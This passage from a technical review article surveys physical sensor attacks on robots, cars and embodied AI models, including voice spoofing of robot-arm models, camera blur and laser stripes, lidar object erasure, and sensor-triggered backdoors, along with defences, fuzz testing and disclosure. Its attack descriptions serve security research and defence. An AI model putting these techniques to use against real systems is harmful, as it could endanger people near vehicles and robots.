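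Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Even 0/10 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 26%. OpenVLA succeeded in only five of ten attempts without an attack, so its drop to three under voice spoofing is weak evidence of an effect. But pi0's fall from ten successes to none is far too large to attribute to chance.

Failures also vary widely in seriousness. Under attack, the arm sometimes dropped objects, collided with its surroundings or grasped the wrong thing. A robot that obeys a false order to stay still also fails its task, but is much less likely to hurt anyone.

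### Whether adversarial training helps

Phantom Menace contains some of the best evidence for work on robust models, which Ji and Xu say leaves the sensor unprotected. Lu and colleagues retrained the four models on data that included 30% attacked images. They applied one of the six camera attacks to each of these images, choosing the type and strength at random.

In the simulator, this raised OpenVLA's success rate on object-moving tasks from zero to 67% under medium ultrasound blur, and on spatial tasks from 45% to 82% under medium laser stripes. When there was no attack, it lowered success rates by about 3% on average. With truncated frames, OpenVLA's success rate on object-moving tasks rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%. Since pi0 could handle the same frames, they must still have contained enough information for a better model to use.

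Lu and colleagues describe the improvement as robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, meaning ones unlike the original training data. But they tested the retrained models on the same six kinds of attack they had added to that data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training protects against kinds it didn't include. Training on five and testing on the sixth would have begun to test this. They also did not report results for retrained models on the real arm, or for any such training against the voice attacks.

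The same gap affects the adversarial training that Ji teaches using Poltergeist's images. A detector trained on blurred images should handle blur better, but an attacker can use stripes instead.

Forgeries are harder to train against. If GhostShot's false cars look enough like real ones, training a detector to ignore them would also teach it to ignore real cars. Ji and Xu are therefore right that a robust model is not enough against forged and erased data, but their own group's results show that training can provide much of the defense against blur and stripes.

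Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AI models can often tolerate noise or limited damage, so an attack that changes a sensor's output may not change the model's conclusion. To succeed, an attacker usually has to shape the signal to exploit a weakness in the model, as Poltergeist did by searching for blur settings.

### How practical the attacks are

Researchers staged all these attacks themselves, with time to prepare and equipment they had chosen. Citing earlier work, Xiao and colleagues warn that attack designers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack, which can exaggerate the threat. They therefore score published attacks on the knowledge required, the greatest range demonstrated, and the cost and size of the equipment. The range scale runs from 10 cm or less to more than 10 metres, and the size scale from a fixed installation to a hand-held device.

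Attacks on microphones have the longest range. Ultrasound has worked from about 20 metres, more than ten times DolphinAttack's best distance in 2017, and lasers have worked from 25 metres. The attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the microphone for either. But a long-range laser usually needs a steady mount such as a tripod, and ultrasonic equipment becomes less portable as its range grows.

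Radiated electromagnetic attacks generally work from a metre or less, although two categories in the group's table have ranges over 5 metres. Finding the frequencies a particular device picks up can be expensive, but repeating the attack may not be. Once Jin and colleagues knew a lidar's weakness, they reproduced three of their four effects with equipment costing less than $200.

The scores have limits. One row of the table can combine several papers, so the longest range and the smallest equipment may belong to different attacks. The "Knowledge" score covers only the sensor, so an attack can score well and still require a lot of information about the AI system. For each attack on the road, the Poltergeist team first took a clear picture of the scene and had a server calculate the right blur.

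Phantom Menace assumes an attacker who doesn't know which sensors the robot contains. But its ultrasound blur depends on resonance in a motion sensor, and Xiao and colleagues classify attacks of that kind as requiring detailed knowledge of the sensor.

Distance and preparation therefore make some targets much more plausible than others. An attacker has time to get close to and aim at an unattended camera or a car waiting at a red light, but has very little time if the car is moving at highway speed. None of these experiments attacked a car at that speed.

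## Defences: what the group recommends and what each layer can do

Xiao and colleagues sort the published defences against signal injection into three levels: inside a sensor's components, around the sensor as a whole, and in the system that uses its readings.

### Better components

In DolphinAttack's equations, a more linear amplifier has a smaller $B$, the size of the squared term. Cutting $B$ to a hundredth makes the false tone a hundred times weaker. But the tone also grows with the square of the ultrasound's strength, so an attacker can restore it by making the ultrasound ten times stronger.

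The false tone grows with the square of the ultrasound's strength, so a filter that reduces the ultrasound to a tenth before it reaches the nonlinear part reduces the tone to a hundredth. A filter placed after that part doesn't help, because the false tone is already at an audible frequency. Some of the distortion arises in the microphone itself, and no electronic filter can come before that. Xiao and colleagues therefore also list changes to the transducer, such as making a microphone insensitive to ultrasound.

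Other component defences stop fluctuations in the power supply from reaching the amplifier, or isolate communication wires from one another. Xiao and colleagues warn that most of these defences treat one component at a time and overlook how components interact. They suggest simulating a sensor's mechanical and electromagnetic behaviour during design.

### Shielding and random timing

Shielding works at the level of the whole sensor, blocking unwanted signals before they reach the circuit. A metal case can keep radio waves away from a gyroscope's wiring. But a microphone needs an opening for sound and a camera needs one for light, and an attacker can send signals through the same opening.

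Randomised sampling instead makes an injected signal harder to control. In the earlier example of aliasing, a 4.5 kHz vibration completed exactly three cycles between samples, so it looked like a constant reading. Suppose the converter delays each sample by a random amount of up to one cycle of the vibration (about 0.22 milliseconds). Each sample then measures the vibration at a random point in its cycle, so over many samples the vibration averages out to about zero. With 100 samples, the typical error in the average is about 7% of the vibration's strength. A real movement that repeats ten times a second changes by at most 1.4% of its strength during such a delay, so the sensor still measures it well.

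Random sampling times make it harder for an attacker to choose the false reading, though the attacker can still add noise. They do not prevent errors from a clipped amplifier, which creates a real constant voltage before the converter samples the signal.

### Checks by the wider system

A system can compare several sensors, look for anomalies or try to repair damaged data. Xiao and colleagues describe an anomaly detector that uses a dummy circuit, which picks up the same electromagnetic interference as the real sensor but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured. Any sizeable output from the dummy is therefore a warning of interference.

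Xiao and colleagues also propose putting several transducers with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer, so that at least one remains unaffected during an attack. With two transducers, a single unaffected one is enough to reveal a disagreement, but identifying the correct reading requires a majority of good readings or other evidence.

Data recovery uses interpolation, signal reconstruction or AI to estimate what the sensor should have reported. This can work for a brief gap in a smooth signal. It is much riskier when the missing lidar points came from a pedestrian, because a plausible reconstruction may show an empty road.

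Xiao and colleagues rate the defences on three-step scales. Their ratings of the burden each one imposes include these:

| Defence | Level | Deployment cost | Impact on use | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More linear amplifier | Component | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Better filter | Component | Medium | Medium | High |
| Shielding | Sensor | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Randomisation | Sensor | Low | Medium | Low |
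| Redundant sensors | System | High | High | High |
| Anomaly detection | System | Medium | Medium | High |
| Data recovery | System | Medium | Low | Medium |

These are expert judgements drawn from a literature review, and Xiao and colleagues call them "qualitative". They did not test the defences against the same set of attacks or price them for the same product. They rate effectiveness as low, moderate or high, so a buyer cannot work out from the ratings how often an attack would fail.

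Some defences can reduce the sensor's ordinary performance. A more sensitive sensor can detect weaker signals, but weaker interference can also disturb it. Filters and shields may block part of the wanted signal or make the device larger and more expensive. Adding a second motion sensor to a drone means redesigning the circuit board and the flight software. Anomaly detection and sensor fusion need computing power and battery life that a small device may not have.

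### Why feedback, fusion and AI protect only in part

Many systems already have features that seem to protect them, such as the closed-loop control a drone uses to stay level. The drone can't physically move fast enough to follow a false reading that swings rapidly back and forth, so the reading has little effect. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which flight controllers withstood most false oscillations above about 5 Hz.

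A steady false reading is more dangerous. A gyroscope measures how fast the heading changes, and the software adds up those changes to obtain the heading itself. If the gyroscope has a constant error $b$, the error in the heading after time $t$ is

$$\int_0^t b\,ds = bt$$

An error of one degree per second becomes 60 degrees in a minute. Growth in this simple case is linear, not exponential as Xiao and colleagues write. Even so, the drone will keep correcting for a rotation that isn't happening. Because aliasing can turn a rapid vibration into a constant reading, a controller that resists vibration may still be vulnerable to attacks by sound.

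Closed-loop control makes sensor readings easier to check. The software can predict the next reading from the commands it sent to the motors and raise an alarm if the actual reading differs. But the alarm has to tolerate gusts of wind and ordinary noise, so a small, persistent error can go undetected.

Sensor fusion can also give a false reading too much influence. Suppose a car combines a GPS position $x_1$ with a lidar position $x_2$, and their uncertainties are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If their errors are independent, the standard estimate is

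$$\hat{x} = w x_1 + (1-w)x_2, \quad w = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

If GPS is accurate to 1 metre and lidar to 0.1 metres, GPS gets about 1% of the weight in the position estimate. A false GPS shift of 2 metres then moves the estimate by 2 centimetres. But on a road with few landmarks, the lidar's uncertainty might rise to 3 metres. GPS would then get 90% of the weight, and the same false shift would move the estimate by 1.8 metres, about half the width of a lane.

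According to Xiao and colleagues, Shen and colleagues exploited this kind of dominance in a system that combined GPS, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion sensors were both uncertain, false GPS signals could control the result. Nashimoto and colleagues found a dominant sensor in systems that estimate tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer.

The underlying problem, according to *Security of Sensor Fusion models under Sensor Physical Attacks* (2024), is that fusion models treat their data as intact. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) argues that research on GPS spoofing has overlooked how a vehicle's own motion affects the attack. *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a 2026 review of 48 studies, describes a shift from attacks on single sensors to attacks that compromise fusion.

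Comparing sensors works best when an attacker can reach only one of them. This is often a reasonable assumption for sound, since different motion sensors usually resonate at different frequencies. It is much weaker for interference on a shared power line, which can reach every redundant sensor. *PowerRadio* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used power and ground wiring to change sensor readings at a distance, bypassing existing protections. A second sensor on the same supply may therefore give the same wrong reading as the first.

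An AI model's tolerance of crude noise is only a partial defence too, because attackers can search for signal settings that change its answer, as the Poltergeist team did. Researchers have also used sensor attacks to trigger backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants in a model during training so that it reacts to the distortion.

### Build protection in, or add it later?

In 2018, Fu and Xu called for systems that tolerate bad components. Such systems need sensors that give software information it can check. Some sensors already collect debugging information internally but never pass it on. Fu and Xu wanted sensors to share this information, along with frequency analyses and confidence indicators, so that software could detect a signal at a known resonant frequency.

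They also suggested comparing sensors that work on different physical principles. For example, a reed switch closes a mechanical contact when it detects a magnetic field, while a Hall-effect sensor produces a voltage. Sound that shakes the switch may not affect the Hall-effect sensor. A magnet would affect both, so this check helps more against out-of-band signals than in-band ones.

Fu and Xu also asked manufacturers to make circuits less prone to resonance, and they praised one company's response to a report of an acoustic flaw. The company advised customers to change how they mounted the sensor's circuit board, because drilling the holes differently can move a resonance out of the range of nearby loudspeakers.

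Seven years later, at the China Computer Federation meeting, Ji said built-in protection, which he prefers, is like "innate gene editing", while protection added later is like a vaccine. Yet Xiao and colleagues, whose paper lists Ji as corresponding author, write that design alone can't eliminate these vulnerabilities. A designer can't stop an attacker from sending an amplifier inputs it wasn't meant to receive.

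The three positions are compatible if built-in protection includes ways to check a sensor as well as ways to harden it. A software update can't use diagnostic information that the sensor's hardware never collects, so sensor designers have to provide for the checking that Fu and Xu want, as Ji recommends.

They still imply different priorities when money is short. Ji's comparison favours buying a better sensor, while Fu and Xu argue for a system that keeps working when the sensor fails. Fu and Xu's rule is safer because designers can protect a sensor only against attacks they anticipate, and billions of existing sensors can't be redesigned. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen give a more basic reason, which is that the conversion of a physical quantity into an analog signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". The system therefore needs other evidence that the reading is true, however good the hardware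 is.

### Newer lidars as an outside test

Lidar is a partial exception, because it can mark the light it sends out and look for the mark in the echo. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan tested nine commercial lidars to see how well such protections work. Earlier studies had each tested only one model.

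Some newer lidars fire their pulses at slightly random times, which makes it hard for an attacker to time a false echo. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond puts the false point 15 metres out of place. Other newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether returning pulses carry the lidar's own pattern. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but the researchers believe the pattern lies in the interval between two pulses. Fingerprinting was originally meant to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another.

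Only one of the nine lidars, an older model, allowed the team to inject a false object with a chosen shape. In Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, Takami Sato credits these two protections with defeating this kind of forgery in newer lidars. But the team found that a rapid stream of laser pulses can hide real objects by overwriting their echoes, without predicting the lidar's timing. This attack could remove enough points to conceal five cars.

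Fingerprinting greatly weakened that attack, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) later overcame it in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* by sending pulses more than 25 times as often. More frequent pulses are more likely to include two that match the secret interval by chance. The new attack removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on each of three commercial lidars. Unlike the earlier attack, it required some knowledge of the lidar's scan timing.

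Lidar attacks also look more practical in the 2025 study than radio attacks do in the Zhejiang group's close-range experiments. The team aimed from the roadside at a car 110 metres away, travelling at 60 km/h. The original hiding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the team gives as the braking distance at that speed. The new version succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. In a separate test, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware failed to detect a car-sized object and crashed into it. The team assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, so an attack on a busy city street could be harder.

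The defences in newer lidars made false objects much harder to create, but attackers could still erase real ones from the lidar's view, which is probably more dangerous for a moving car. A more complex fingerprint would help, but it needs more laser pulses. Doubling the number of pulses doubles the average laser power, which may endanger people's eyes, and power used for authentication shortens the lidar's range.

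These attacks use in-band light, so Xiao and colleagues' theory of hardware flaws does not cover them. They are still good evidence about built-in protection, because researchers used them to defeat a defence in products already on sale.

### Finding and disclosing flaws

Engineers have to find a weakness before they can fix or disclose it, and the search usually takes an expert and many trials. *PhyFuzz*, a 2026 paper by Zheng, Wu and colleagues including Ji and Xu, presents a way to automate this search. It adapts fuzzing, a method of testing software by giving it unexpected inputs and watching for failures.

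Their system sends sound, laser light or radio waves at a sensor, varying the signal's strength, frequency, phase and modulation. It first records the sensor's normal behaviour, including the usual range of features such as the average and the amount of fluctuation. After each test signal, it measures how far those features have moved outside their normal range. It then scores the signal:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.2 \times \text{deviation} + 0.8 \times \text{novelty}$$

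Deviation is the size of the abnormal response, and novelty is its distance from the most similar response seen so far. The system makes small changes to the highest-scoring signals and tests the new versions. Because novelty counts for more than deviation, the system looks for new kinds of misbehaviour instead of rediscovering the same one.

Zheng and colleagues tested 13 sensors of nine types and found 46 vulnerabilities, six of them previously undisclosed. They counted how a signal enters a sensor separately from how the circuit turns it into a false reading, so one attack can contribute two vulnerabilities. The largest shift in readings was 47% of the full range for one microphone but 0.3% for a CCD camera. The team used no extra amplifier in these tests, but with one, the camera's pictures became overexposed or striped.

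The team compared PhyFuzz with a sweep test, which steps through frequencies in order, on four sensors. On average, PhyFuzz was 27 times faster at finding the greatest variety of flaws. That average depends heavily on one microphone, for which it was 76 times faster; for a gyroscope, it was less than three times faster. A full search takes between two and fourteen hours for each kind of signal, which seems practical for a manufacturer testing a new model.

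PhyFuzz doesn't need an expert to run it, but its test signals are based on known attacks, so it may be better at finding familiar flaws in new sensors than at finding new kinds of flaw. Zheng and colleagues also left out lidar and other active sensors, because a tester can easily detect their main weakness, missing authentication, by replaying their signals.

The team reported the six new vulnerabilities, at first mostly to distributors. Most acknowledged the reports and promised to notify the manufacturers. After the team contacted them directly, two manufacturers asked for details and passed them to their security teams. The paper does not record any fixes.

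When it is too late to redesign a sensor, Xiao and colleagues want the manufacturer at least to acknowledge its out-of-band vulnerabilities in the data sheet. Disclosure could also help attackers, but a company building a robot has more to gain from it. Attackers can already buy the same sensor and test it, while the company may have hundreds of parts to choose and no laboratory for testing them.

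However, a data sheet could not list every dangerous frequency precisely. For two well-studied motion sensors, Zheng and colleagues found vulnerable frequency ranges somewhat different from those in earlier research, and they suggest that production batches may vary. A useful data sheet would therefore give ranges with a margin and describe the test conditions.

At the 2025 meeting, Ji called for security standards, testing tools and shared test platforms for embodied AI, with evaluation and protection throughout a system's life. The meeting's closing recommendations included the same ideas. Repeating tests throughout that life makes sense because repairing or replacing a part could create new resonances, just as the original mounting can. Certifying components is not enough. Jin and colleagues made lidars malfunction even though their internal modules had undergone strict electromagnetic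 compatibility testing.

A standard would also have to specify what a robot should do when it detects a possible attack. Participants at the meeting agreed that embodied AI should be able to protect itself and reduce its functions in high-risk conditions. But attackers can exploit a protective response, as Jin and colleagues did when they blinded a lidar by triggering its fault protection. A car that switches off a suspect sensor may give the attacker the result they wanted, so the standard would need to require tests of the response as well as the detection.
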